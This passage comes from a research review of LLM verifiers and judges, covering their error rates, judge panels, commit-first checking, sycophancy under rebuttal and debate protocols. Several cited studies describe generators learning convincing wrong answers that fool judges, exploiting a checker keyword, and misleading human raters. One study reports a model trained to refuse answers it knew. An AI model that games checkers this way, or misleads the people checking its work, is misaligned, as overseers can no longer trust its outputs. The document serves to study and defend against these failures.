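Without the principles, the model used the extra information to write more checks, and the verifier rejected more correct attempts. Zhang and colleagues ran most configurations only once, on 58 tasks for this benchmark, but a drop of this size is unlikely to be only noise. Even with the principles, verifiers from the complete system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

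### Difficulty, generator and verifier

A verifier's error rates also depend on the questions and on the model that answers them. Zhou and colleagues separated these effects by using 15 models as both generators and verifiers on maths, knowledge and language-reasoning questions. They defined a question's difficulty by how often the 15 models answered it correctly. The verifiers reasoned before giving a verdict and saw no reference answers.

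Harder questions mainly increased false rejections. The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a mistake in their own solution could make them reject a correct answer. On hard questions, 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a mistake. False acceptances did not consistently rise or fall with difficulty.

Stronger generators mainly led verifiers to accept more wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the generators on questions they all sometimes got wrong, so the drop isn't simply due to strong models failing on different questions. Weak generators often contradict themselves, while a strong one can make an early mistake and reason consistently from it, which leaves fewer visible signs of error.

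As a rough illustration, suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers from either generator, and that 40% of the weaker generator's answers and 80% of the stronger one's are correct. With the rejection rates above, filtering raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 66% for the weaker generator, but only from 80% to 82% for the stronger one. J falls from 0.63 to 0.12. A developer who upgrades the generator but still assumes the verifier's old error rates would greatly overestimate how much the verifier helps.

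A stronger verifier helps most on questions of medium difficulty, where verifiers' accuracy rose steadily with their ability to solve the questions themselves. On hard maths questions, the gains levelled off at a J of about 0.3. On hard language-reasoning questions, the verifiers did worse than chance, and stronger ones did no better. Neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B helped much on very easy questions, on very hard ones or with strong generators, so GPT-4o was barely more useful in those cases.

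Pairing a weak generator with a strong verifier can work well. On a set of fairly easy maths questions, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points without a verifier and by 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. These models are old, so the exact figures won't carry over to current systems, but the main patterns held when Zhou and colleagues tried a larger verifier, Qwen3-235B.

### Judgements without a clear answer

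Some tasks have no answer key, so the only available labels are people's opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

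Researchers' initial preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, where chance is 50%, so labels made without this process would have carried little information. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and limited how often each proposal could appear. They estimate that researchers agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. A stricter method, which covers only 50 of the pairs, gives 83%.

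The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs. Most of the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points.

Baig and colleagues identified two causes of the poor results. Swapping the order of the proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A developer can check for both problems by having the model judge each pair in both orders and with parts of the prompt removed, to see whether the verdict changes.

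Models can also favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported this bias in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, and Zhang and colleagues cite it as a weakness of language-model judges. If the same model generates and checks answers, the bias could raise the false acceptance rate on the answers the pipeline produces. A test set with only one model's answers can't reveal the bias, so it should also include answers from other models and human work of known quality.

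The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that human evaluators found 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects at least as good as a professional's, while an AI judge's figure was almost three times as high. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge's figure was about two and a half times the human one. The judge still ranked the models in the right order, so it could help choose between systems but not decide whether a client should accept a project. Judging the work is hard partly because it takes professional software. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a flawed 3D model, and a judge could notice the flaws only by opening the 3D model itself.

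### Why a fixed test may not predict a loop

Even a careful test on fixed answers misses the decline described earlier, in which a verifier becomes less reliable as the generator changes. *Checking the Checkers* treats this decline as a hypothesis for verifiers that compare answers with a reference, because there is little direct evidence for it.

The pattern of mistakes also matters, and an average error rate doesn't show it. Suppose a generator keeps giving wrong answers to 100 questions, the verifier has a false acceptance rate of 5%, and the pipeline allows ten attempts per question.

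| How the verifier makes its mistakes | Questions where a wrong answer gets through |
|---|---|
| At random, on 5% of attempts | About 40 |
| Always on the same five questions | 5 |
| Whenever the answer contains a certain phrase, which the generator learns to use | Up to 100 |

A fixed test with one answer per question could give 5% in all three cases. Testing several answers per question would distinguish the first two. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study that found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, though question difficulty may explain some of that. Finding the third case requires deliberately searching for wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

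Training experiments show that the harm from verifier errors can depend on whether the generator can exploit them. In one experiment, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%. In another experiment, the checker also rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python". The generator learned to exploit this, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Training against a verifier therefore also needs a hidden correctness check.

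Better accuracy on a fixed test doesn't guarantee a better generator either. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier, xVerify, that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker on fixed answers but improved training results by only 0.8 points. In another study, a checklist-based judge was less accurate than specialised scoring models on a standard test but trained better generators. The study of TikZ drawings found that the result of a repair loop also depends on the quality of the advice.

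The most direct remedy is to keep measuring the verifier on answers from the loop itself. *Checking the Checkers* recommends reporting both error rates on the generator's own answers at the start and end of training. In a deployed pipeline, people can label a random sample of accepted answers and another of rejected ones. Suppose the verifier accepts 480 of 1,000 answers, and 56 of 100 sampled acceptances and 6 of 100 sampled rejections turn out to be correct. Scaled to all 1,000 answers, this means the verifier accepted about 211 of 700 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 30%, and rejected about 31 of 300 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 10%. Labelling only the accepted answers would give the precision, but not how many correct answers the verifier rejects.

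## Why verifiers accept convincing wrong answers

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained a small model to win the approval of a judge nearly five times its size. One problem said that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and asked how many they drew altogether. The small model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 and set out the sum neatly, but gave the total as 31. The judge accepted this answer, although the correct total is 41.

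A generator can become more persuasive without any intention to deceive. Training makes accepted answers more likely, and an accepted wrong answer earns the same reward as an accepted correct one. Wrong answers with obvious faults therefore become rarer, while convincing ones remain. If convincing wrong answers are easier to produce than correct ones, the generator will produce more of them. Choosing the answer that the verifier scores highest out of several also favours convincing mistakes, even with no training. Text written to sway a verifier can raise its false acceptance rate too.

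### Higher pass rates without better answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this drift on grade-school maths. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training question, then judged them without a reference answer. Training made the answers it accepted more likely than those it rejected. When generating answers, the model had to use a short JSON format with its reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers for it to accept as the judge.

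Zhou measured accuracy with a hidden correctness check, a program that compares each final answer with the known one. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to its results, so the generator could not learn to satisfy it. After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 new questions had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%.

A control experiment used the same data and training method but rewarded answers that matched the known answer. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than a point, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were tidy solutions with arithmetic errors. They were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so the generator wasn't just padding its answers.

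The drift doesn't happen every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five.

Wang found a similar pattern with a different training method and fixed judges. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, acceptance of a half-billion-parameter model's answers to new questions rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a one-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. Stronger judges were harder to fool, but even Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance of the half-billion-parameter model's wrong answers rose from 16% to 47%. A control that rewarded true correctness raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter generator by 5.4 points but made no clear difference to the smaller one. A bad reward therefore doesn't explain why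 the smaller model failed to improve, although it probably explains why its accuracy fell.

Selection alone can produce a large gap between how often a verifier accepts answers and how often they are correct. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judge them itself. Choosing the judge's favourite of the 16 instead of taking a single program widened the gap from 20 percentage points to 59. The share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

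*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed the same weakness in repair loops. GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays five times, using scores and feedback from a second copy of itself. The judge's scores climbed and stayed high, while human ratings fell in the last round. Another copy of the judge, given each essay without the earlier drafts and feedback, produced scores close to the human ones. The gap was clear when the author and judge models had the same amount of history, but was no longer statistically significant when one had more than the other. It was also smaller with GPT-4. Giving the judge a fresh context for each draft is therefore an easy precaution, although the study used its fresh judge only to score the essays, not to guide the revisions.

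What a generator learns from a lenient judge may depend on the task. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions from memory. On training questions, a judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers from the model it had trained was 34 points higher than other judges' rate. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, because the model had memorised particular wrong answers. But rewarding long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs, so style did carry over. A convincing style is probably more likely to carry over than a convincing false fact.

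### The gap between pass rate and accuracy

The gap that Zhou measured follows from the verifier's two error rates. As shown earlier, the pass rate is the false acceptance rate plus J times accuracy, the share of the generator's answers that are correct. Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate and writing J out in full gives:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate − accuracy × false rejection rate

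Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of the correct ones, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. In one of the trained runs, the judge accepted 90.6% of the wrong answers and rejected about 3.5% of the correct ones. Accuracy was 20%, so the gap was 0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035, or about 0.72. The average gap over three runs was 0.735.

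The gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. This follows from arithmetic, although Zhou presents it as a testable bound. The bound still helps identify pipelines at risk, because a generator that is usually right leaves little room for inflation. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, its accuracy was 83.6%, so the gap could be at most 16.4 points. After training, the gap was 8.6 points.

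However, a small gap doesn't mean the verifier is good. In that last case, it accepted 54% of the wrong answers. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If 80% of answers are correct and the verifier accepts 40% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones, the gap is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0. The pass rate equals the accuracy, yet one in ten accepted answers is wrong. A growing gap is still a good warning sign during training.

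### Why judges fail together

An obvious defence is to ask several judges from different model families and accept an answer only if they all agree. Zhou had other judges re-examine the wrong answers from one of the runs, without any further training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the judge used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
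| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three must accept | 44% | 55% |
| All three, if their errors were independent | 24% | 47% |
| Qwen3-14B (not on the panel) | 57% | 77% |

Even in this run, its best of three, the panel was only slightly stricter than Llama alone. On average across the three runs, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training. The fifth row multiplies the three judges' separate rates, which gives the panel's false acceptance rate if their errors were independent. Before training, shared errors nearly doubled the panel's actual rate. After training, most of the problem was that each judge had become too easy to convince. Even with independent errors, the panel would have accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

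Zhou attributes the judges' shared errors to a common sense of plausibility. Without a known answer, each judge relies partly on whether the solution looks right, and solutions that look right to one judge tend to look right to the others. Suppose half of the wrong answers look bad, and each of three judges accepts 10% of them. The other half look good, and each judge accepts 90% of those. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers, so if their errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of them. But all three accept about 73% of the good-looking ones and almost none of the others, which is about 37% of wrong answers overall. If training makes every wrong answer look good, that rises to 73%. A majority vote would accept even more wrong answers, since it needs only two of the judges.

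Training the generator against the whole panel raised the panel's false acceptance rate from 41% to 73%. The rate for Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the training, also rose, from 56% to 85%, so the generator had evidently learned something that convinces judges in general.

Strong judges also share mistakes on ordinary answers that nobody has optimised. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than a single judge. Frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open models, but a mixed panel of eleven was slightly less accurate than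 the three frontier judges.

Even unanimous agreement among judges can be weak evidence if they tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on how pairs of sentences relate. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for judges who were equally accurate but made errors independently. "Right" here means agreeing with most of 100 human annotators, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

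Raising the threshold for acceptance keeps out more wrong answers, but it can also do harm that overall accuracy doesn't show. Yue and Vance made a judge strict enough to accept only 35% of answers and gave the generator half a point for replying "I don't know". The judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before, even though the test questions were not in its training set. A majority vote of five equally strict judges had much the same effect, because all five had low confidence in the same answers.

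### Making the checker commit to its own answer

In Zhou's most useful result, changing the order in which the judge worked reduced false acceptances. When the prompt told the judge to recompute the solution and reject the answer if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers after training. With commit-first checking, the judge had to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the candidate's, and the pipeline accepted the candidate only if the two matched. This lowered the false acceptance rate to 1.2%, even though the candidate's solution was in the prompt both times.

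A judge told to recompute the answer is probably influenced by the solution it has just read. Committing to its own answer before reading the solution gives it an independent answer to compare. But this also replaces an open-ended judgement with a simple check of whether two answers match, and the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributes.

Hiding the candidate's answer altogether worked equally well. On the full test set, the judge accepted 97% of the correct answers and about 1% of the wrong ones, for a J of 0.96. This kind of check accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs when it was used as the training reward. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the better reward prevented inflation but didn't help the generator solve more problems.

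Some of the independent solver's advantage may come from longer reasoning rather than independence. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the independent solver, which worked through the problem without seeing the candidate answer, could use up to 2,048. On the same answers from two inflated runs, the ordinary judge accepted more than 60% of the wrong ones, while the independent solver accepted 1% or less.

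The method has a simple limit on its false acceptance rate. The checker can accept a wrong answer only if its own answer is the same wrong answer, so:

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − checker's accuracy on the questions that the generator gets wrong

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when it could reason, which puts the limit on the rate of accepting wrong answers near 7%. The measured rate of 1.2% is lower because two wrong answers often differ. If the checker and generator tend to make the same mistakes, the rate rises towards the limit. The recompute prompt's 71.9% is far above the limit, so the judge's verdicts weren't independent of the answers it read.

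A developer should measure the checker's accuracy on the generator's failures, since these are usually harder than average. Its mistakes also cause false rejections.

In Zhou's setting, a deployed pipeline would do better to drop the generator and use the checker's own answers, which are right on 93% of all the questions. Commit-first checking would pass about 20% of the generator's answers, and about 95% of those would be correct. The method makes more sense for producing a training reward, or when the generator and checker are about equally good and make different mistakes.

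### When the checker can't solve the problem

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, looked for commit-first checking in the default judge prompts of eight popular evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 relevant configurations used it. Nine had prompts instructing the judge to work through the problem with the candidate answer already visible, much like the recompute prompt that failed for Zhou. All nine prompts were apparently copied from the same original, including a typo.

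Gozel then ran a search that repeatedly generated eight programs and kept the two that scored best. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Hidden tests measured correctness separately. One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals, and most of the programs also merged neighbours such as 1–2 and 3–4, which do not touch. The judge identified the faulty line, described what it did and cited that behaviour as a reason for full marks.

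| Task | High-scoring but wrong programs (of 96, two runs), ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the second task, commit-first checking replaced the search's preference for convincing answers with a preference for programs that shared the judge's mistake. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations, and in one run the final programs scored exactly as well on the hidden tests as that solution.

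Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses such judges, suggests a cheap test in which the developer has the judge solve the task several times and runs its solutions on tests it hasn't seen. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the duration task in all three attempts, which correctly predicted that the method would fail there. It solved the interval task only once in three attempts, so it could easily have committed to a wrong solution there too. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, and as an ordinary judge it gave high scores to only 4 wrong programs out of 96. A stronger model is therefore not always the better checker for a given task. The evidence comes from just four small programming tasks, and two of them produced no wrong programs to catch.

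Zhou also found that the checker has to be able to do the task. When choosing among 16 programs, committing first cut an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 to 23 points, but raised the gap from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The larger judge's gap was still sizeable, perhaps because two correct programs can look very different, unlike two correct sums, which have the same total.

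The method does not cover essays, designs and long proofs because they have no short final answer to match. Two good essays can reach different conclusions, and two valid proofs can have few lines in common. Zhou suggests that a checker could commit to a rubric or a set of tests before it reads the answer, but has not tested this.

### Making errors easier to see

A checker that can't produce a comparable answer has to judge the generator's explanation. Training the generator to win approval can make that harder for people too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on a reward meant to represent human preferences raised people's approval of a model's programs by 14.3% but barely improved correctness. The share of programs that people misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

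Rewarding only correct answers has a different drawback: it can make solutions harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model this way on grade-school maths, and its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

To address this, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large generator and a small verifier. In each round, the verifier first learns to separate correct solutions from wrong ones. The generator is then rewarded for convincing the verifier in two roles, with correct solutions as the "helpful" prover and with wrong ones as the "sneaky" prover. The next verifier trains on both, so it learns from the wrong answers that fooled the last one. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to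 find convincing errors, and people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. Training requires problems with known answers, and the method didn't work well when the verifier was as large as the generator.

It also lowered accuracy compared with training for correctness alone, a loss known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of this loss by using one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check, without changing the answer. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the older game. But they did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

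In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measure whether explanations are verifiable, meaning that they help a reader tell whether the answer is correct. Readers first judge some answers without explanations. The answers are then split into four groups by whether they are correct and whether readers judged them correctly. The score is the average of the four groups' accuracies when readers judge with the explanation. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, because they are right on both groups of correct answers and wrong on both groups of incorrect ones.

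In a test with 19 students, people judged 83.6% of maths answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. Each figure comes from only about 150 judgements, so the drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped. For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used language models as readers. More accurate generators tended to write less verifiable explanations, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Preference training also seemed to make errors harder to spot. On grade-school maths, readers with an explanation caught 71.7% of one model's previously missed errors before this training and 60.2% after it.

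Rewriting the explanations in a clearer style didn't reliably help, and it lowered the scores of all three models tested on grade-school maths. Making uncertain answers sound more hesitant made little difference, because the models often didn't know when they were wrong. Adding new information worked better. For maths, a model compared each solution with several alternatives and marked where they disagreed, which raised the score by 2 to 8 points. This didn't work consistently for factual questions, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead checked each claim and another model rewrote the explanation with notes on the flagged claims, for a gain of 3 to 9 points. A pipeline with such a fact-checker could also use its findings directly in the verdict, without relying on a reader to interpret the rewritten explanation.

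## What happens when generator and critic argue

Some pipelines let the generator answer its critic. Suppose the critic objects that step 3 of a proof has a gap, and the generator replies that the step follows from a well-known theorem. The critic may then drop a valid objection because the reply sounds confident, or the generator may abandon a correct proof just because the critic disagrees. Both are examples of sycophancy, which means agreeing with someone at the expense of accuracy.

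### The same rebuttal in two settings

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether the way an argument is presented changes how models respond to it. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions from five datasets. They then picked questions on which two models disagreed, so that the first model was right about half the time and the other was right whenever the first was wrong.

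Each model saw the other model's answer and reasoning in two settings. In the follow-up setting, the model answered first and then received them as the user's next message. In the side-by-side setting, the model saw both answers at once and had to choose the more accurate one. The table shows the share of rebuttals that each of five models accepted.

| Model | Wrong rebuttals, follow-up | Wrong rebuttals, side by side | Correct rebuttals, follow-up | Correct rebuttals, side by side |
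|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |

Seven of the eight models, all but GPT-4o-mini, accepted both correct and wrong rebuttals more often in the follow-up setting than in the side-by-side setting. J for this decision is the acceptance rate for correct rebuttals minus the rate for wrong ones. It averaged 0.21 in the follow-up setting and 0.25 in the side-by-side setting. Only Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout became much worse at telling good rebuttals from bad. For the other six models, J changed by less than 0.04, so the setting mainly changed how readily they accepted rebuttals.

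That still matters if most rebuttals are wrong, as they would be if the critic's objections were usually valid. Suppose 70 of 100 rebuttals are wrong and the critic behaves like GPT-4.1. It would drop about 16 valid objections and 15 mistaken ones in the follow-up setting, compared with about 9 valid and 12 mistaken ones in the side-by-side setting.

Detailed reasoning also swayed the models when it was wrong. In the follow-up setting, they abandoned 16.4% of their correct answers on average when the message gave only a different answer, 34.3% when it included about half of the reasoning, and 45.2% when it included all of it. Still, the rebuttals they accepted tended to be better argued than the ones they resisted.

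The blunt reply "The answer should be C" made models abandon 75.7% of their correct answers, although it gave no reasons. The formal message with only an answer had far less effect, but it also asked the model to consider its earlier analysis. Tone may not explain the whole difference, because a model could also read the blunt reply as an instruction.

This suggests that a pipeline should not add the generator's rebuttal to the critic's conversation as a new user message. A safer design is to open a new session, present the objection and the rebuttal side by side under neutral labels, and ask which is right. Kim and Khashabi give users similar advice, but they tested models defending answers, and a model defending an objection might behave differently.

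### How often models abandon correct answers

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) removed most of the social pressure. They had models write arguments of one to ten sentences for wrong options on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In a fresh session, a model answered the question. If it was right, the researchers showed it one of its own arguments for a wrong option, without saying who had written it, and asked again.

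Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. The researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, and that reasoning might have helped them resist. The rate also varied by subject. Averaged over models, it was 20.9% for elementary mathematics and 80.8% for moral disputes, where it is easier to make a plausible case for another option.

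Longer arguments had no consistent effect. The two smaller of the three Qwen models gave way about ten points more often to ten-sentence arguments than to one-sentence arguments, while the most stable models gave way slightly less often. Nikeghbal and colleagues contrast this with Kim and Khashabi's result, but the two may be compatible, because Kim and Khashabi's shortest message contained no argument, whereas every message in the Nikeghbal study contained at least one sentence of argument. The presence of an argument may matter more than its length.

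These models had already given the correct answer and still changed it. Having the checker answer first therefore protects a pipeline only if the software compares the two answers itself and doesn't let the checker revise its answer after reading the candidate's reasoning.

When models faced arguments written by other models, 77% of the variation in results came from which model was challenged and 12% from which model wrote the argument. The models least swayed by challenges also wrote the most persuasive wrong arguments. Of the most effective arguments for each question, GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4% and Llama-3.1-8B wrote 3.7%. Pairing a strong generator with a weak critic therefore exposes an easily swayed model to persuasive arguments.

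A low rate of abandoning correct answers isn't enough to show good judgement, because a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly. The study did not test whether correct arguments could lead a model to fix wrong answers. A developer choosing a critic should give it both valid and invalid rebuttals and calculate J, as in the example above.

### Trusting its own earlier claims

Models also put too much trust in text they are told they wrote. Nikeghbal and colleagues repeated their test with a note telling the model that it had produced the wrong argument in an earlier session. All seven models gave in to it more often, by 7.1 points on average and 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B.

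In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) found a similar effect in mathematics. They took problems from 2025 competitions, had GPT-5-mini turn them into false but plausible statements, and had a former Olympiad medallist check the results. When asked to prove the 504 false statements, GPT-5 wrote a "proof" for 29.0% of them and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.2%. On proof problems, GPT-5 did this more often when it couldn't solve the original version (47.7%) than when it could (21.5%).

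In another experiment, the researchers asked each model to invent a theorem, secretly replaced its reply with a false statement, and asked it to prove that statement as its own theorem. The share of false statements that models tried to prove rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. A repair loop could cause the same problem if it keeps the model's earlier drafts in the conversation, since a mistake in one draft can become a premise in the next.

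Self-checking reduced the problem but did not remove it. Petrov and colleagues tried two methods on two Qwen models, without the planted theorems:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no checking | 55.6% | 65.1% |
| Choosing the best of four answers, with the model as judge | 50.2% | 56.5% |
| Repeated self-verification and revision | 43.1% | 57.5% |

The figures are the shares of false statements that the models "proved". With best-of-four, the judge often passed over an answer that had identified the flaw and chose a convincing false proof. Just telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before trying to prove it lowered its rate by 34.1 points. Because that is a different model, the result doesn't show that the instruction works better than a checking loop, but the instruction takes much less compute and is worth trying first. Many of the gains came from answers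 that corrected the statement without saying so and proved the true version. A verifier that reads only the proof might miss that it proves a different statement.

### Debates between several models

In a debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied five-round debates between two or three models, using Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B or both. In some debates, a judge model chose the final answer.

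They measured three things:

- **Disagreement collapse rate:** among debates that start with a disagreement in which at least one model is right, the share that don't end with everyone right (or, if there is a judge, with the judge choosing correctly)
- **Negative agreement rate:** how often a debater gives up a correct answer during a disagreement
- **Sycophancy score:** a rating from 0 to 100, given by GPT-5-mini, for how far a model echoes others without reasoning independently

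Across debaters, the sycophancy score correlated at 0.902 with the rate of giving up correct answers. Across judges, it correlated at 0.639 with collapse. The debaters' correlation is weaker evidence that sycophancy makes debates fail than it looks, because part of it is built in. GPT-5-mini's instructions were to look for models that changed their responses to match others, so the score partly counts the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

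Debate without a judge often did no better than one model alone. On commonsense questions, Qwen3-32B scored 85.5% by itself, 83.6% when debating a copy of itself and 81.0% when debating Llama. Adding a judge raised the Qwen–Llama result to 86.5%. But judges were not especially good at settling disagreements. In two-model debates where one side had started with the right answer, they failed 36% to 46% of the time. Choosing between a right answer and a wrong one by coin toss would fail 50% of the time.

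Yao and colleagues then used eight system prompts to make debaters more or less agreeable, from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that avoids conflict. Teams of only peacemakers generally did worst. The researchers recommend mixing the two roles because many of the best combinations were mixed, but on commonsense questions the best Qwen–Llama pair was two troublemakers.

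The evidence against all-peacemaker teams is stronger than the evidence for any particular mix. The best of 45 combinations of two Qwen debaters scored 83.87%, a quarter of a point above debaters with no assigned role. A gap that small could easily arise by chance when picking the highest of 45 results. Even the best Qwen–Llama pair, at 82.1%, scored below Qwen alone. Changing the judge's role made little difference, so adding a judge seems more useful than tuning any model's role.

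### A structured exchange

*Trust but Verify* tries to make the argument itself more informative. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call their method prover-verifier deliberation, with the generator as the prover. It works as follows:

1. The generator chooses an answer, states in one sentence why it is correct, and supports it with three to five claims that the verifier can check separately.
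2. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim.
3. After a challenge, the generator defends that claim and can revise its answer.
4. The exchange ends when the verifier accepts or rejects. If it has done neither after 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected.

The two models keep separate conversation histories, so the verifier never sees the generator's private reasoning. The pipeline treats an answer as high-confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the generator has never changed it. The pipeline can withhold other answers or send them to a stronger model or a person.

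In one example, the question was how to design a quick test for a retrovirus, which stores its genes as RNA. The generator claimed that the RNA must be converted to DNA before sequencing. The verifier objected that modern machines can read RNA directly. The generator replied that conversion was the standard method for clinical tests and kept its answer, which the verifier then accepted. The generator had weakened "must" to "standard", but its answer, which was correct, counted as unrevised because the rule tracks only changes to the answer, not to the argument for it.

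The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and each step has a known chance of exposing a false claim. This mathematical guarantee doesn't carry over to language models, because the chance that a model's questions will expose an error is unknown.

Sedoc and colleagues' main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the generator and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, 77% of answers were high-confidence, and 84.2% of those were correct, compared with 52.2% of the rest. The paper's appendix gives quite different figures for what appears to be the same set-up, with 54.5% of answers high-confidence and 93.5% of those correct. That is about 24 wrong answers among 152 high-confidence ones in one run and 7 among 108 in the other, so a developer shouldn't rely on either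 figure alone.

A simpler method did about as well. When Sonnet answered each question eight times and the pipeline kept only unanimous answers, precision was 91.5% at 72% coverage. This took eight calls per question, compared with about three for the exchange. The two methods also catch different errors. When a stricter prompt told the verifier to challenge by default, the exchange withheld 8 of the 12 unanimous answers that were wrong. Answers that passed both tests made up 54% of the total, and 96.3% of them were correct.

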